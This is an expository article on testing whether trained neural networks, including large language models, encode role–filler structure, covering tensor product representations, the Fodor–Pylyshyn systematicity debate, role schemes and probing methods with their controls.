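# Testing trained neural networks for role–filler structure

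## What role–filler structure is and what a test for it asks

Role–filler structure is a way of describing a complex object, such as a sentence, a list or a logical formula, as a set of elements (fillers) in positions (roles). In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the role of agent (the one who acts) and "dogs" the role of patient (the one acted upon). A programmer can write this structure explicitly into a conventional computer program. A neural network stores vectors, which are lists of numbers, and training adjusts the network until its outputs are right, without specifying which numbers should stand for "agent". Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the late 1980s about whether such vectors can have constituents in any serious sense, and researchers have since built tests that look for role–filler structure in networks not designed to have it.

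The interest in structure comes from the study of meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) describes the traditional view that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents together determine the meaning of the whole.

### The binding problem

Suppose a network gives each word a vector and represents a sentence by the sum of its word vectors. Let "cats" be (1, 0), "dogs" be (0, 1), and "chase" be any vector c. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" then both get the vector (1, 1) + c, because the order of the terms doesn't change a sum. The vector therefore doesn't show who chases whom. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a representation would also fail for arithmetic, where 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4, and for logic, where "if P then Q" differs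 from "if Q then P".

The sum lacks a binding, a record in the representation of which filler goes with which role. The binding problem is the question of how a network can make such a record. Cognitive scientists first posed it about the brain, which has to join pieces of information such as a feature and its position.

An obvious repair is to give every word–role combination its own vector, such as one for cats-as-agent and another for cats-as-patient. The two sentences then get different sums. But 10,000 words and 20 roles would need 200,000 vectors, compared with 10,020 if words and roles had separate vectors. The combination vectors are also unrelated, so a network that had learned cats-as-agent would have learned nothing about cats-as-patient. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, think that a natural language would need a hopelessly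 large number of these vectors. That is a reason to doubt that trained networks work this way, though only an experiment can rule it out. The alternative is systematic binding, which combines every role with every filler in the same way.

### The tensor product representation

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) gives a general method for systematic binding. The first step is to rewrite the structure as an unordered set of filler–role pairs. For example, the string "aba" becomes a in first position, b in second position and a in third. The pairs preserve the string's order because each includes a position.

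Each filler then gets a vector f and each role a vector r, and the recipe binds them with the tensor product, written f ⊗ r. For two vectors this is simply a table of all the products of one number from f with one number from r. The last step adds up the tables. The tensor product representation (TPR) of the whole structure is therefore

Σ f ⊗ r,

with one term for each filler–role pair. Addition does no harm at this point, because the information about who does what already sits inside each term.

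As before, cat = (1, 0) and dog = (0, 1). Let agent = (1, 0) and patient = (1, 1). This example omits the verb because it is the same in both sentences, but a full version would give it its own role and term. Each product is a matrix with one row for each number in the filler and one column for each number in the role. For "cats chase dogs", cat ⊗ agent has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and dog ⊗ patient has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). Their sum has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). For "dogs chase cats", dog ⊗ agent has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and cat ⊗ patient has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Their sum has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the two sentences get different matrices, as they should.

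Unbinding reverses binding and recovers the filler of a given role. Each role needs an unbinding vector u whose dot product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with every other role's vector. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. For agent, the vector (1, −1) works because its dot product with the agent vector (1, 0) is 1 and its dot product with the patient vector (1, 1) is 1 − 1 = 0. For patient, (0, 1) works. To recover a role's filler, the sentence's matrix is multiplied by that role's unbinding vector, which means taking the dot product of each row with it.

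| Sentence | Rows of the matrix | Times (1, −1), for the agent | Times (0, 1), for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (1, 0), cat | (0, 1), dog |
| dogs chase cats | (1, 1) and (1, 0) | (0, 1), dog | (1, 0), cat |

Multiplying Σ f ⊗ r by u turns each term into f times the number r · u. This number is 1 for the role in question and 0 for the others, so only that role's filler remains.

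Smolensky proved that exact unbinding is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If agent and patient shared the vector (1, 0), both sentences would produce the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), and no procedure could tell them apart. Even when the role vectors are independent, overlap between them causes errors in a cruder method that uses the role vector itself as the unbinding vector. Multiplying the matrix of "cats chase dogs" by agent, (1, 0), gives (1, 1), an equal mixture of cat and dog. Smolensky calls the unwanted part an intrusion. Its size relative to the correct filler is the dot product of the two role vectors divided by the squared length of the role vector being unbound. This ratio is 1 for agent and one half for patient, for which the method returns (1, 2), which is mostly dog.

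### Structure that no single number shows

Nobody expects to open a trained network and find the matrix from the example. The tests therefore use a looser form of the hypothesis, in which the network's vector is

W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b.

The entries of the summed matrix are written as one long list. The weight matrix W stretches and rotates this list and changes its number of entries, and the vector b shifts the result. W and b are the same for every input. This is called an affine transformation.

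Even a mild choice of W hides the pattern from a human reader. Write m₁ to m₄ for the four entries of the sentence matrix, row by row, and let the network's vector consist of these four numbers:

- m₁ − m₂ + m₄ − 1
- m₁ − m₂ − m₄ + 2
- m₂ + m₃ − m₄ + 1
- m₃ − m₂ − m₄ + 3

"Cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 2, 1, 3) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (−1, 2, 3, 3). Each of the four numbers depends on both nouns, and none of them is enough to identify the agent in every sentence. The first, for example, is 0 for both "cats chase cats" and "dogs chase dogs". But the agent is easy to recover from all four numbers, x₁ to x₄. Its vector is ((x₁ + x₂ − 1)/2, (x₃ + x₄ − 4)/2), which is (1, 0), cat, for the first sentence and (0, 1), dog, for the second. The same two formulas work for every sentence that these words can form. McCoy and colleagues make the general point geometrically: W and b can make the individual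 numbers look irregular while the points keep a regular arrangement in space, and a later part of the network can easily undo the transformation. This assumes that W does not erase the differences between structures, as a sufficiently narrow W would.

The formula can also be wrong, which makes it worth testing. If it holds, replacing "cats" with "birds" as the agent must shift the vector by the same amount whether the patient is dogs or mice, because all the other terms, including b, cancel when we subtract one vector from the other. Smolensky noted a version of this for the strings ax, bx, ay and by, whose four vectors cannot all be linearly independent, however one represents the bindings. A trained network is a complicated nonlinear system, and nothing forces its vectors into this pattern, so McCoy and colleagues stress that an attempt to fit the formula might not succeed.

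### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

The argument behind these tests comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple connected units. They defended what they called the classical view, which holds that complex mental representations have constituents, as a sentence has words, and that mental processes respond to this structure. One operation can therefore apply to every representation of the form "P and Q", whatever P and Q are.

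Their example compares two machines. The classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever "A&B" appears, it writes "A". The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" whose activity excites a second node labelled "A". Both machines infer "A" from "A&B", but only the expression on the tape literally contains an "A". The "A&B" node has a label with parts but no parts itself, and the machine would run the same way under any labels. Philosophers call the actual occurrence of a representation its tokening, as opposed to its merely being computable from something that occurs. The classical machine tokens "A" whenever it tokens "A&B", while the connectionist machine can token "A&B" without tokening "A".

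Fodor and Pylyshyn's main reason for thinking this matters to psychology was systematicity. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. That is unsurprising if both thoughts are built from the same constituents, but if each thought is an unstructured node, a mind might have one and lack the other. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) describes the challenge to connectionists as explaining systematicity "without merely implementing a so-called classical architecture". The last condition matters because Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network can implement a classical machine, but denied that it would then be a rival theory of the mind.

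They also considered giving each combination its own code, with features such as John-subject and Mary-object. They argued that this fails for the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, because the features record two agents, two patients, a loving and a hating, which fit equally well with John loving Sally and Bill hating Mary. Finer features, such as being the agent of a loving of Mary, remove the ambiguity, but their number then approaches the number of sentences in the language. TPRs have part of this problem too, because they distinguish only the structures that the chosen roles distinguish. Smolensky observed that adding the pairs "ab" and "cd" using only the roles first and second gives the same result as adding "ad" and "cb".

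Smolensky wrote that his work on TPRs began as a response to this attack. Philosophers have since classified that response using a distinction that van Gelder drew in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989) and developed in a longer article the following year. A representational scheme has concatenative compositionality if every complex expression contains tokens of its constituents, as "(P&Q)" contains a "P". It has functional compositionality if there are general, effective and reliable procedures for building expressions from their constituents and for taking them apart, whether or not the constituents physically occur in the result.

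Van Gelder's example of the second kind without the first is a notation that replaces each logical formula with a number. If the negation sign is 3 and the letter P is 5, "not P" becomes 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Factorising 1944 recovers 3 and 5 by a fixed recipe, but neither numeral appears in "1944". Van Gelder names Smolensky's tensor products as another case. The final vector in the worked example, (1, 2, 1, 3), fits this description because no part of it is the vector (1, 0), yet the recipe returns (1, 0). A different choice of roles would change this. If agent had been (1, 0) and patient (0, 1), with no W or b, the agent's vector would appear unchanged in the first column of the matrix and the patient's in the second. Smolensky lists this arrangement as a special case of the TPR and notes that many earlier networks used it.

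Van Gelder thought that functional compositionality was enough, in principle, to explain systematicity, although he conceded that connectionists had barely begun to devise processes that respond to such structure. A separate dispute is whether a constituent counts as tokened if one can recover it but not point to it. In 1990, Smolensky judged existing learning methods too weak for a network to find a representation of linguistic structure unaided. He added that if networks ever managed it, someone would still have to explain how the representation worked.

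### Networks, vectors and probes

Networks have since managed it, at least judging by their behaviour, and researchers now test trained networks to explain how. The network being tested is called the target network. Like most networks, it works in layers. Each layer takes in vectors, transforms them using weights fixed in training, and passes new vectors on.

In some networks, an encoder turns the input into a vector, and a decoder produces the output from that vector. McCoy and colleagues begin with such a network, which reverses lists of letters. They trained ten copies, and all ten correctly reversed every test list, none of which was used in training. Since the decoder receives only the encoder's vector, that vector must hold both the letters and their positions. A test for role–filler structure has to determine how the vector holds them, which the perfect scores do not show.

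Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have no such single vector. They are transformers, a type of network that splits text into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and keeps a vector for each token at every layer. This use of "token" is unrelated to the philosophers' tokening. "Dogs jump." typically gives three vectors per layer, one for each word and one for the full stop. In the seven language models that McCoy and colleagues examined, each vector has between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received for each token. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and most tests on language models read their vectors from it.

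The simplest tool for reading a network's vectors is a probe, a small model trained to predict some property of the input from them, such as which word is the agent. A linear probe only multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant, and picks the answer with the highest score. Zhang and McCoy point out that this is the same kind of operation as unbinding. If a network's vectors follow the TPR formula, one can work out the weights of a good linear probe from the formula.

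### Four questions, from weak to strong

The weakest test is whether the structure can be decoded. If a probe can identify the agent and the patient in sentences it was not trained on, the vectors carry that information. But they could encode it in many ways, including a separate code for each pair, and the target network may never use what the probe detects.

A more demanding test is whether one formula captures the vectors. The experimenter trains an explicit TPR, called the role–filler fit, to reproduce the target network's vectors from a list of fillers and roles. The experimenter then replaces the real vectors with the fitted ones and measures the substitution accuracy, which is the share of inputs on which the target network still answers correctly. A high score is evidence about the form of the finished vector, but McCoy and colleagues expressly do not claim that the network computes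 tensor products to produce it. They also warn that a successful fit can make distinctions that the target network does not. For example, a fit that numbers list positions from both ends would succeed on a network that numbers them only from the left.

Even a good fit does not establish systematic binding. If the fit has enough dimensions for all its filler vectors to be linearly independent, and all its role vectors too, then W can map each filler–role pair to any vector, so the formula can reproduce a table of separate codes. The test must therefore check whether the formula extends to new pairs. McCoy and colleagues, for instance, train a fit on sentences in which "scientist" occurs but is never the subject, then test it on sentences in which "scientist" is the subject. A table would have no entry for that pair. A fit that succeeds must build the vector from what it learned separately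 about the word and the role, and it can succeed only if the target network combines them in the same regular way.

The hardest question is whether the network uses the structure. An experimenter can test this with constituent surgery, which subtracts one fitted role–filler term from the vector and adds another. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, the input is "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the edit moves "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's. If the network relies on the structure, it should then behave as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Fodor and Pylyshyn's second commitment requires the same thing. By their definition, a system that contains well-formed symbolic expressions is not classical unless its operation depends on how those expressions are put together.

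## Choosing the roles, the rival hypotheses and the vectors to test

Before measuring anything, an experimenter must decide which role each filler has, which simpler explanations the inputs must exclude, and which of the network's vectors to examine. A fit can fail on a well-structured network if the roles are unsuitable. Even with suitable roles, it can succeed because of one of the simpler explanations.

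### Role schemes

In a list of letters, the fillers are simply the letters. The roles are harder to choose, because there are many reasonable ways to describe a position. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, compared six role schemes on lists of digits. (RNNs, or recurrent neural networks, read their input one element at a time.) For the list Q M Z C, the six schemes give these roles:

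| Letter | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Tree position | Wickelrole | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | first | fourth-to-last | (0, 3) | left, left | #_M | present |
| M | second | third-to-last | (1, 2) | left, right | Q_Z | present |
| Z | third | second-to-last | (2, 1) | right, left | M_C | present |
| C | fourth | last | (3, 0) | right, right | Z_# | present |

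A bidirectional role counts the letters before and after a given letter. McCoy and colleagues mention earlier evidence that people encode letter positions this way when they spell.

Wickelroles, which go back to a 1969 proposal by Wayne Wickelgren, describe a letter by its two neighbours, with # for the edge of the list. The 26 letters and the edge marker give 27 × 27 = 729 roles, compared with 21 bidirectional roles for lists of up to six letters. McCoy and colleagues dropped the scheme for sentences in 2018 as unmanageable, since the neighbours can be any words in the vocabulary. Wickelroles also don't always identify the list. A A B A A A and A A A B A A contain the same six filler–role pairs, so no vector built from those pairs can distinguish them.

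A tree position is the path from the top of a tree to a letter. A list has no tree, so the experimenter has to supply one. The table assumes that Q M Z C divides into (Q M) and (Z C). For digits, the 2018 paper used a fixed rule that repeatedly joins the smallest digit other than the last to its right-hand neighbour. The pair then takes that neighbour's value, so the list 3116 becomes (3 ((1 1) 6)).

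The schemes make different predictions about a network's vectors. McCoy and colleagues used equations between sentence vectors to show this in 2018, for example:

I see now − I see = you know now − you know

With left-to-right roles, "I" and "see" have the same roles in "I see now" as in "I see", so they cancel and both sides of the equation reduce to "now" in third place. With right-to-left roles, "see" is second-to-last in the longer sentence and last in the shorter one, so it doesn't cancel and the equation fails. The equation also holds for a bag of words, so we need other equations to distinguish left-to-right roles from a bag of words.

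Sentences allow grammatical roles as well. For their simplest sentences, McCoy and colleagues use only subject, verb and object. For more varied ones they use the syntactic path, which lists the grammatical relations leading from a word up to the main verb. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the roles are:

- helped: main verb
- doctor: subject, main verb
- clever: adjective, subject, main verb
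- lawyer: object, main verb

Each "the" has its own syntactic path, which runs through the noun it belongs to. Moving "after the match" to the front of the sentence would change the left-to-right roles of all these words but not their syntactic paths.

Tasks outside language need their own roles. McCoy and colleagues wrote a separate role scheme for each task they gave GPT-OSS-20b, a language model from OpenAI. In the expression 7 + −6 * 3, the role of the 6 records that it is the second digit, it is negative, and the only operator so far is a plus sign. The operators matter because multiplication comes before addition. In a computer program, a role might be "second letter in the list stored as x".

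### Explanations that the inputs must exclude

The bag-of-words scheme is the null hypothesis because it records which elements are present but not their arrangement. To rule it out, the experimenter needs inputs with the same elements in different orders and a task where order matters. Copying a list, reversing it or interleaving it (so that Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z) would qualify, but sorting letters alphabetically would not. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues tested sentence encoders dating from 2013 to 2017 and found that a bag of words came close to matching most of them on everyday sentences.

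Linear position can also pass for grammatical role. In "The spy helped the poet" and every other sentence of that form, the subject is second from the left and fourth from the right. A network that recorded only positions would look exactly like one that recorded subjects and objects. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, separate role from position with families of four sentences. In each family, one noun is either agent or patient and comes either first or second:

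| Role of "doctor" | Place | Sentence | Log-odds of "doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent | first | The doctor treated the lawyer. | +8.75 |
| agent | second | The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | +8.37 |
| patient | first | The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | −1.00 |
| patient | second | The lawyer treated the doctor. | −2.38 |

The last column comes from asking a language model "Who treated someone?" after each sentence. Each number is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "doctor" to that of "lawyer", so a positive number favours "doctor". The sign matches the role in all four sentences, and position affects only the size. Because the model's answers distinguish the roles, it makes sense to ask how its vectors do so.

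Always labeling the first noun as the agent would be right for two of the four sentences, no better than guessing, and so would always labeling the doctor as the agent. But a probe could still succeed by combining position with the word "by". Actives and passives also don't separate grammatical subject from position, because the subject comes first in all four sentences.

Dawlah and colleagues repeat the design with clefts and relative clauses, which break these patterns. In the cleft "It was the lawyer who the doctor treated", the doctor is the agent and the subject of "treated" but comes second, and there is no "by". The same is true of the relative clause in "The lawyer who the doctor treated left". A rule that worked for all these constructions would have to be close to a grammar. They also add datives to contrast givers with recipients, which brings the set to 600 families, or 2,400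 sentences, built from three pairs of nouns.

Fixed templates, however, are sometimes better than varied sentences for testing a fit on pairs it has not seen, and McCoy and colleagues mostly use them for this. In a fixed template, withholding "doctor" as subject also keeps it out of the subject's position in the sentence. In varied sentences, "doctor" might appear in that position with another role, and if the network partly encodes position, the fit would then include some information about the missing pair.

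The crossed families can't exclude atomic codes, which use a separate vector for each filler–role pair, because a network with such codes would handle all four sentences correctly. The usual objection is that atomic codes require many more vectors. For 80 nouns in 20 positions, they require 80 × 20 = 1,600, while separate vocabularies for fillers and roles require only 80 + 20 = 100.

This objection is weaker in a small experiment. The simplest sentences that McCoy and colleagues use have 80 possible subjects, 16 verbs and 80 possible objects. They form 80 × 16 × 80 = 102,400 sentences, but 80 + 16 + 80 = 176 atomic codes would cover them all. A fit trained on tens of thousands of these sentences could easily learn all 176 codes, so only a test on unseen pairs can exclude this rival hypothesis.

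### Which vector to examine

The vector to test is easiest to choose when a network has a bottleneck, a single vector through which all information about the input must pass. A network has a bottleneck if its encoder passes only one vector to its decoder. A standard encoder-decoder transformer does not have one, because its decoder can access a separate vector for every letter, and each of these may encode only its own letter. To find out how a transformer represents several letters in a single vector, McCoy and colleagues built a version whose decoder can access only the vector at the first position. The encoder can include information from the whole list in that vector, and training forces it to do so.

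In a language model, the experimenter needs a hypothesis about where the information is. The models in these studies work from left to right, so a token's vector can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. "Doctor" therefore has the same vector in "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer", since the model has processed only "The doctor" at that point. A probe on this vector gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is wrong about one of them. Even the best possible probe would therefore reach only 75% on the four sentences of the family.

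Dawlah and colleagues tried both the noun's own vector and the vector of the sentence's last token. At the noun, their linear probes reached 59% to 64% on noun pairs absent from the probe's training, where the highest possible accuracy was 75%. At the last token, accuracy was 97.5% or higher when the probe had trained on the same nouns, but it fell to 28% on new pairs, well below chance. They attribute the fall to the probing setup. A likely factor is that nothing in the last token's vector marks which of the two nouns the probe has to classify. With a familiar pair, the probe can learn which noun is always the target, but it has no way to learn this for a new pair. That would explain a fall to chance, but not below it.

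For whole sentences, McCoy and colleagues choose the vector of the full stop, the first position at which a left-to-right model has processed the whole sentence. In support, they cite Razzhigaev and colleagues (2025), who reconstructed the preceding text reasonably well from the vectors of punctuation marks; Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found information about a statement's truth in such vectors; and Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found information about sentiment there. The reconstruction result is the most relevant of the three, because a vector could encode truth or sentiment without recording who did what to whom.

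McCoy and colleagues also checked this assumption in their own models before fitting any formula. For five layers of each of seven language models, they trained a new decoder to write out the preceding sentence or list from the full stop's vector alone. An answer counted as correct only if it had every word in the right place. The decoders were perfect on the simple subject–verb–object sentences at every layer. They typically scored above 85% on lists of three to five nouns and above 50% on more complex sentences.

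The perfect scores rule out a pure bag of words, because a decoder given one would have to guess whether the captain helped the baker or the baker helped the captain, and would be right only about half the time. But the decoder is a separate network, so its success doesn't show that the language model itself uses the full stop's vector.

The alternative is to examine every token and let the language model produce the answer. McCoy and colleagues do this with GPT-OSS, for all 25 layers and every token whose vector varies between inputs. They then need a hypothesis about what each vector contains. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" might contain only "helped", or also "The" and "spy".

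For the second possibility they use roles that name two positions, so "spy" in the vector for "helped" has the role "subject noun, in the verb's vector". They do this because one word can affect others differently. In "The tall poet helped the spy", "tall" describes the poet, so it should affect the vector for "poet" differently from the vector for "spy".

### Why a good fit does not identify the scheme

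A bidirectional fit can match a network that uses only left-to-right roles by giving the same vector to every role with the same position from the left. For example, (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) and so on all mean "second from the left", so they can share a vector. For lists of up to six letters, the fit's 21 roles would then have only six distinct vectors.

More generally, one scheme covers another, meaning it can fit whatever the other fits, if each of its roles determines the corresponding role in the other. The role (1, 2) determines both "second" and "third-to-last", so the bidirectional scheme covers both one-way schemes. Every scheme covers the bag of words. A scheme with more roles doesn't necessarily cover one with fewer. The Wickelrole Q_Z doesn't determine a letter's position from either end, so the 729 Wickelroles don't cover the six left-to-right roles. In the letter experiments of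 McCoy and colleagues, the Wickelroles always did worse than the 21 bidirectional roles.

When bidirectional roles fit a network well, comparing them with simpler schemes helps narrow down which roles the network uses. In 2018, for example, McCoy and colleagues found that left-to-right roles fit a list-copying network far better than right-to-left roles, which suggests that the network relied mainly on each item's position counted from the left.

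A stricter method would remove distinctions from a successful scheme until any further removal lowered the accuracy. McCoy and colleagues recommend this but don't do it, because they want to know whether networks use TPRs at all, not which ones. The same caution applies to their GPT-OSS results, because they assume one scheme for all 25 layers and their fits could succeed even if each layer held only part of the information.

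A failed fit is ambiguous too. None of the six role schemes from 2018 fitted a network that both read and wrote its lists in two directions. McCoy and colleagues considered that the network might use roles they had not tried, a code other than a TPR, or no robust code at all. The last possibility would help explain why it copied only 83% of lists correctly.

Soulos and colleagues (2020) reduced the guesswork with a version of the fit that learns its own roles. McCoy and colleagues (2026) still used roles written by hand, because they wanted to study how networks encode a structure that the experimenter already understands, without also having to discover the structure.

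## Probing for who did what to whom

Linguists divide a sentence about an event into a predicate, usually the verb, and its arguments, the phrases that name the participants. Each argument has a semantic role, its part in the event. In "Mary pushed John", Mary is the agent and John the patient. "John was pushed by Mary" makes John the grammatical subject but leaves the semantic roles unchanged. Collections of labelled text number the core roles, such as ARG0 for Mary and ARG1 for John, and use other labels for non-core roles such as purpose and cause.

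To test whether a network's vectors encode these roles, an experimenter freezes the network's weights and runs labelled sentences through it. The experimenter stores the vectors of the relevant tokens, trains a probe to predict the role labels from them, and scores the probe on sentences not used in its training.

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) standardized this procedure as edge probing in *What do you learn from context?*. The probe receives the vectors for two stretches of text, such as "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", and predicts the relation between them. It takes a weighted average of the vectors in each stretch, joins the two averages, and feeds the result to a small two-layer network. The probe doesn't receive the other words of the sentence, so any information about them must come through the vectors.

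The target networks date from 2017 and 2018. The scores below are F1 scores from 0 to 100, which combine the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels found. For "words alone", the probe received vectors that don't depend on the rest of the sentence.

| Network | Core roles, words alone | Core roles, in context | Other roles, words alone | Other roles, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
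| CoVe | 56.2 | 81.0 | 67.7 | 78.8 |
| ELMo | 73.6 | 92.6 | 75.4 | 84.1 |
| GPT | 65.1 | 92.0 | 73.9 | 84.1 |
| BERT-large | 76.3 | 94.6 | 76.9 | 86.9 |

Context adds 18 to 27 points for core roles and only 9 to 11 for the others. But the words alone give high scores, because "strawberry ice cream" is rarely the agent of "eat". Nearby words explain much of the remaining performance. When Tenney and colleagues gave the probe plain word vectors for two extra tokens on each side, it reached 80–90% of ELMo's performance on core roles.

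### Sentences in which the words don't settle the roles

In "The chef chopped the onion", the nouns' meanings suggest the same roles as the word order. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, studied nouns for which the two conflict. They trained a probe for each layer of BERT and GPT-2 to distinguish subjects from objects in ordinary text, and sorted the test nouns by whether the word's context-free vector already suggested the right role. The probes were accurate at every layer for nouns where it did. For the others, probes on early layers followed the word's meaning, and accuracy rose only towards the middle of the network. Most nouns in ordinary text belong to the first group, so the average over all nouns was high at every layer and hid this difference.

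Papadimitriou and colleagues also swapped subjects and objects to make sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". In the higher layers, the probes classified the nouns correctly in both versions, so the vectors there reflect word order even when it conflicts with the words' meanings. But the swap doesn't separate grammatical role from position, because the subject comes first in both versions. As a check, they scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places. Probes trained on the scrambled sentences were close to chance on the difficult nouns, which suggests that rough position isn't enough to classify them. The check is weaker for short clauses, where such moves can reverse the order of the nouns, as when "The chef chopped the onion" becomes "The chopped onion chef the".

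Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, released between 2018 and 2023, on sentences in which either noun could plausibly be the agent. They first compared sentence vectors without a probe. In all four models, the vector for "The lawyer saved the author" was closer to that for "The author saved the lawyer" than to that for "The author was saved by the lawyer". People, in contrast, rated sentences with the same roles as more similar. Sentence form therefore influences the vectors more than roles do. The vectors could still encode roles, because the similarity measure uses every number in the vector and the roles might affect only a few.

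Denning and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier using 1,200 sentences about giving, in twelve constructions such as "It was the woman that was given the milk by the man". The classifier received the difference between two sentence vectors and had to judge whether the same person was the giver in both sentences. They trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the other two. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, where chance is 50%. In the best layer, from GPT-2, accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions were left out of training.

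These low scores are compatible with a TPR. If the vectors followed the formula, exchanging the man and the woman would shift a sentence vector by δ, and exchanging them back would shift it by −δ. There would be no such shift between two sentences with matching roles. A linear classifier can't put zero on one side of its boundary and both δ and −δ on the other. The 99.5% score means that the pairs must sometimes have contained another cue, perhaps from the order of subtraction.

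Roles were clearer in BERT's attention heads, which compute weights that set how strongly each token's vector draws on the vectors of other tokens. The classifier reached 79% using ten of these weights from a single head. In most constructions, the verb drew more on the agent than on the patient. BERT therefore computes something that tracks roles, but these weights control how information moves between vectors and aren't constituents of a sentence vector.

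### What the probe may have learned by itself

A probe with enough capacity can memorise labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this capacity with labels that have no linguistic content. Their control task draws a random label C(v) for each word v in the vocabulary and gives that label to every occurrence of the word. They then define

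selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tried this with ELMo's vectors on part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The second probe's extra 0.1 points could easily come from its greater ability to memorise. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

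The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property being probed, but this standard is too lenient for semantic roles. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects that control tasks are unlike language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. The objection is more serious for roles, because almost any noun for a person can be the agent in one sentence and the patient in the next, and a control task based on words leaves out this variation.

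*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported that its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. By that measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, though other results in the study suggested otherwise. Researchers attribute success on a control task to the probe because they assume that the vectors don't contain the random labels. But a vector that identifies a word also determines that word's label.

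A control task can be based on something other than the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) bases one on position, which is also the main confound for roles. Its probes predict whether patching in a vector from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a vector's position. One control shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same shuffle would show whether a role probe detects more than a noun's place in the sentence.

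Information-theoretic probing replaces accuracy with mutual information, which measures how much a vector reduces uncertainty about the role:

I(role; vector) = H(role) − H(role | vector).

H(role) is the uncertainty about the role before reading the vector, and H(role | vector) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With two equally common roles, H(role) is 1 bit. Log loss penalizes a probe for giving the right answer a low probability. A probe's average log loss on new sentences can't be lower than H(role | vector), so a loss of 0.3 bits shows that the vector carries at least 0.7 bits about the role. Stronger probes give tighter estimates, so this approach gives no reason to prefer simple ones.

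But finding role information in a representation is weak evidence of structure. As Hewitt and Liang observe, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves the whole input. A list of word vectors in order would pass such a test. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations. A probe that memorises the labels needs more bits, so the measure reflects how easily the probe can extract them as well as whether it can. Voita and Titov find that this measure doesn't need the careful tuning that selective probes do.

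As another baseline, Tenney and colleagues replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word level with random matrices. The randomised network still mixes information from neighbouring words, and its vectors scored better than words alone. ELMo's learned weights accounted for over 70% of its total improvement over words alone, and the untrained architecture accounted for the rest.

The most direct safeguard against a probe memorising words is to test it on words absent from its training. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can't beat chance on such words by memorisation.

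### Role information inside and outside the J-space

Dawlah and colleagues applied several of these safeguards to Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, language models from 2025 and 2026. They asked whether role information lies in the J-space, a part of the residual stream.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, defined the J-space to capture what a model is ready to put into words. They start from the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final layer's vector changes in response to a small change in each number in an earlier layer's vector. For each layer ℓ, they average this table over 1,000 prompts, and over effects on the current token and all later ones, to get a matrix J_ℓ. They then multiply J_ℓ by W_U, the matrix that turns a final-layer vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.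 Each row of the product W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token, such as "doctor".

The J-space is the set of weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. The part of a model's vector that lies in the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance but has a large effect on the model's answers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another using only the J-space parts of the concepts' vectors, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used only the parts outside the J-space.

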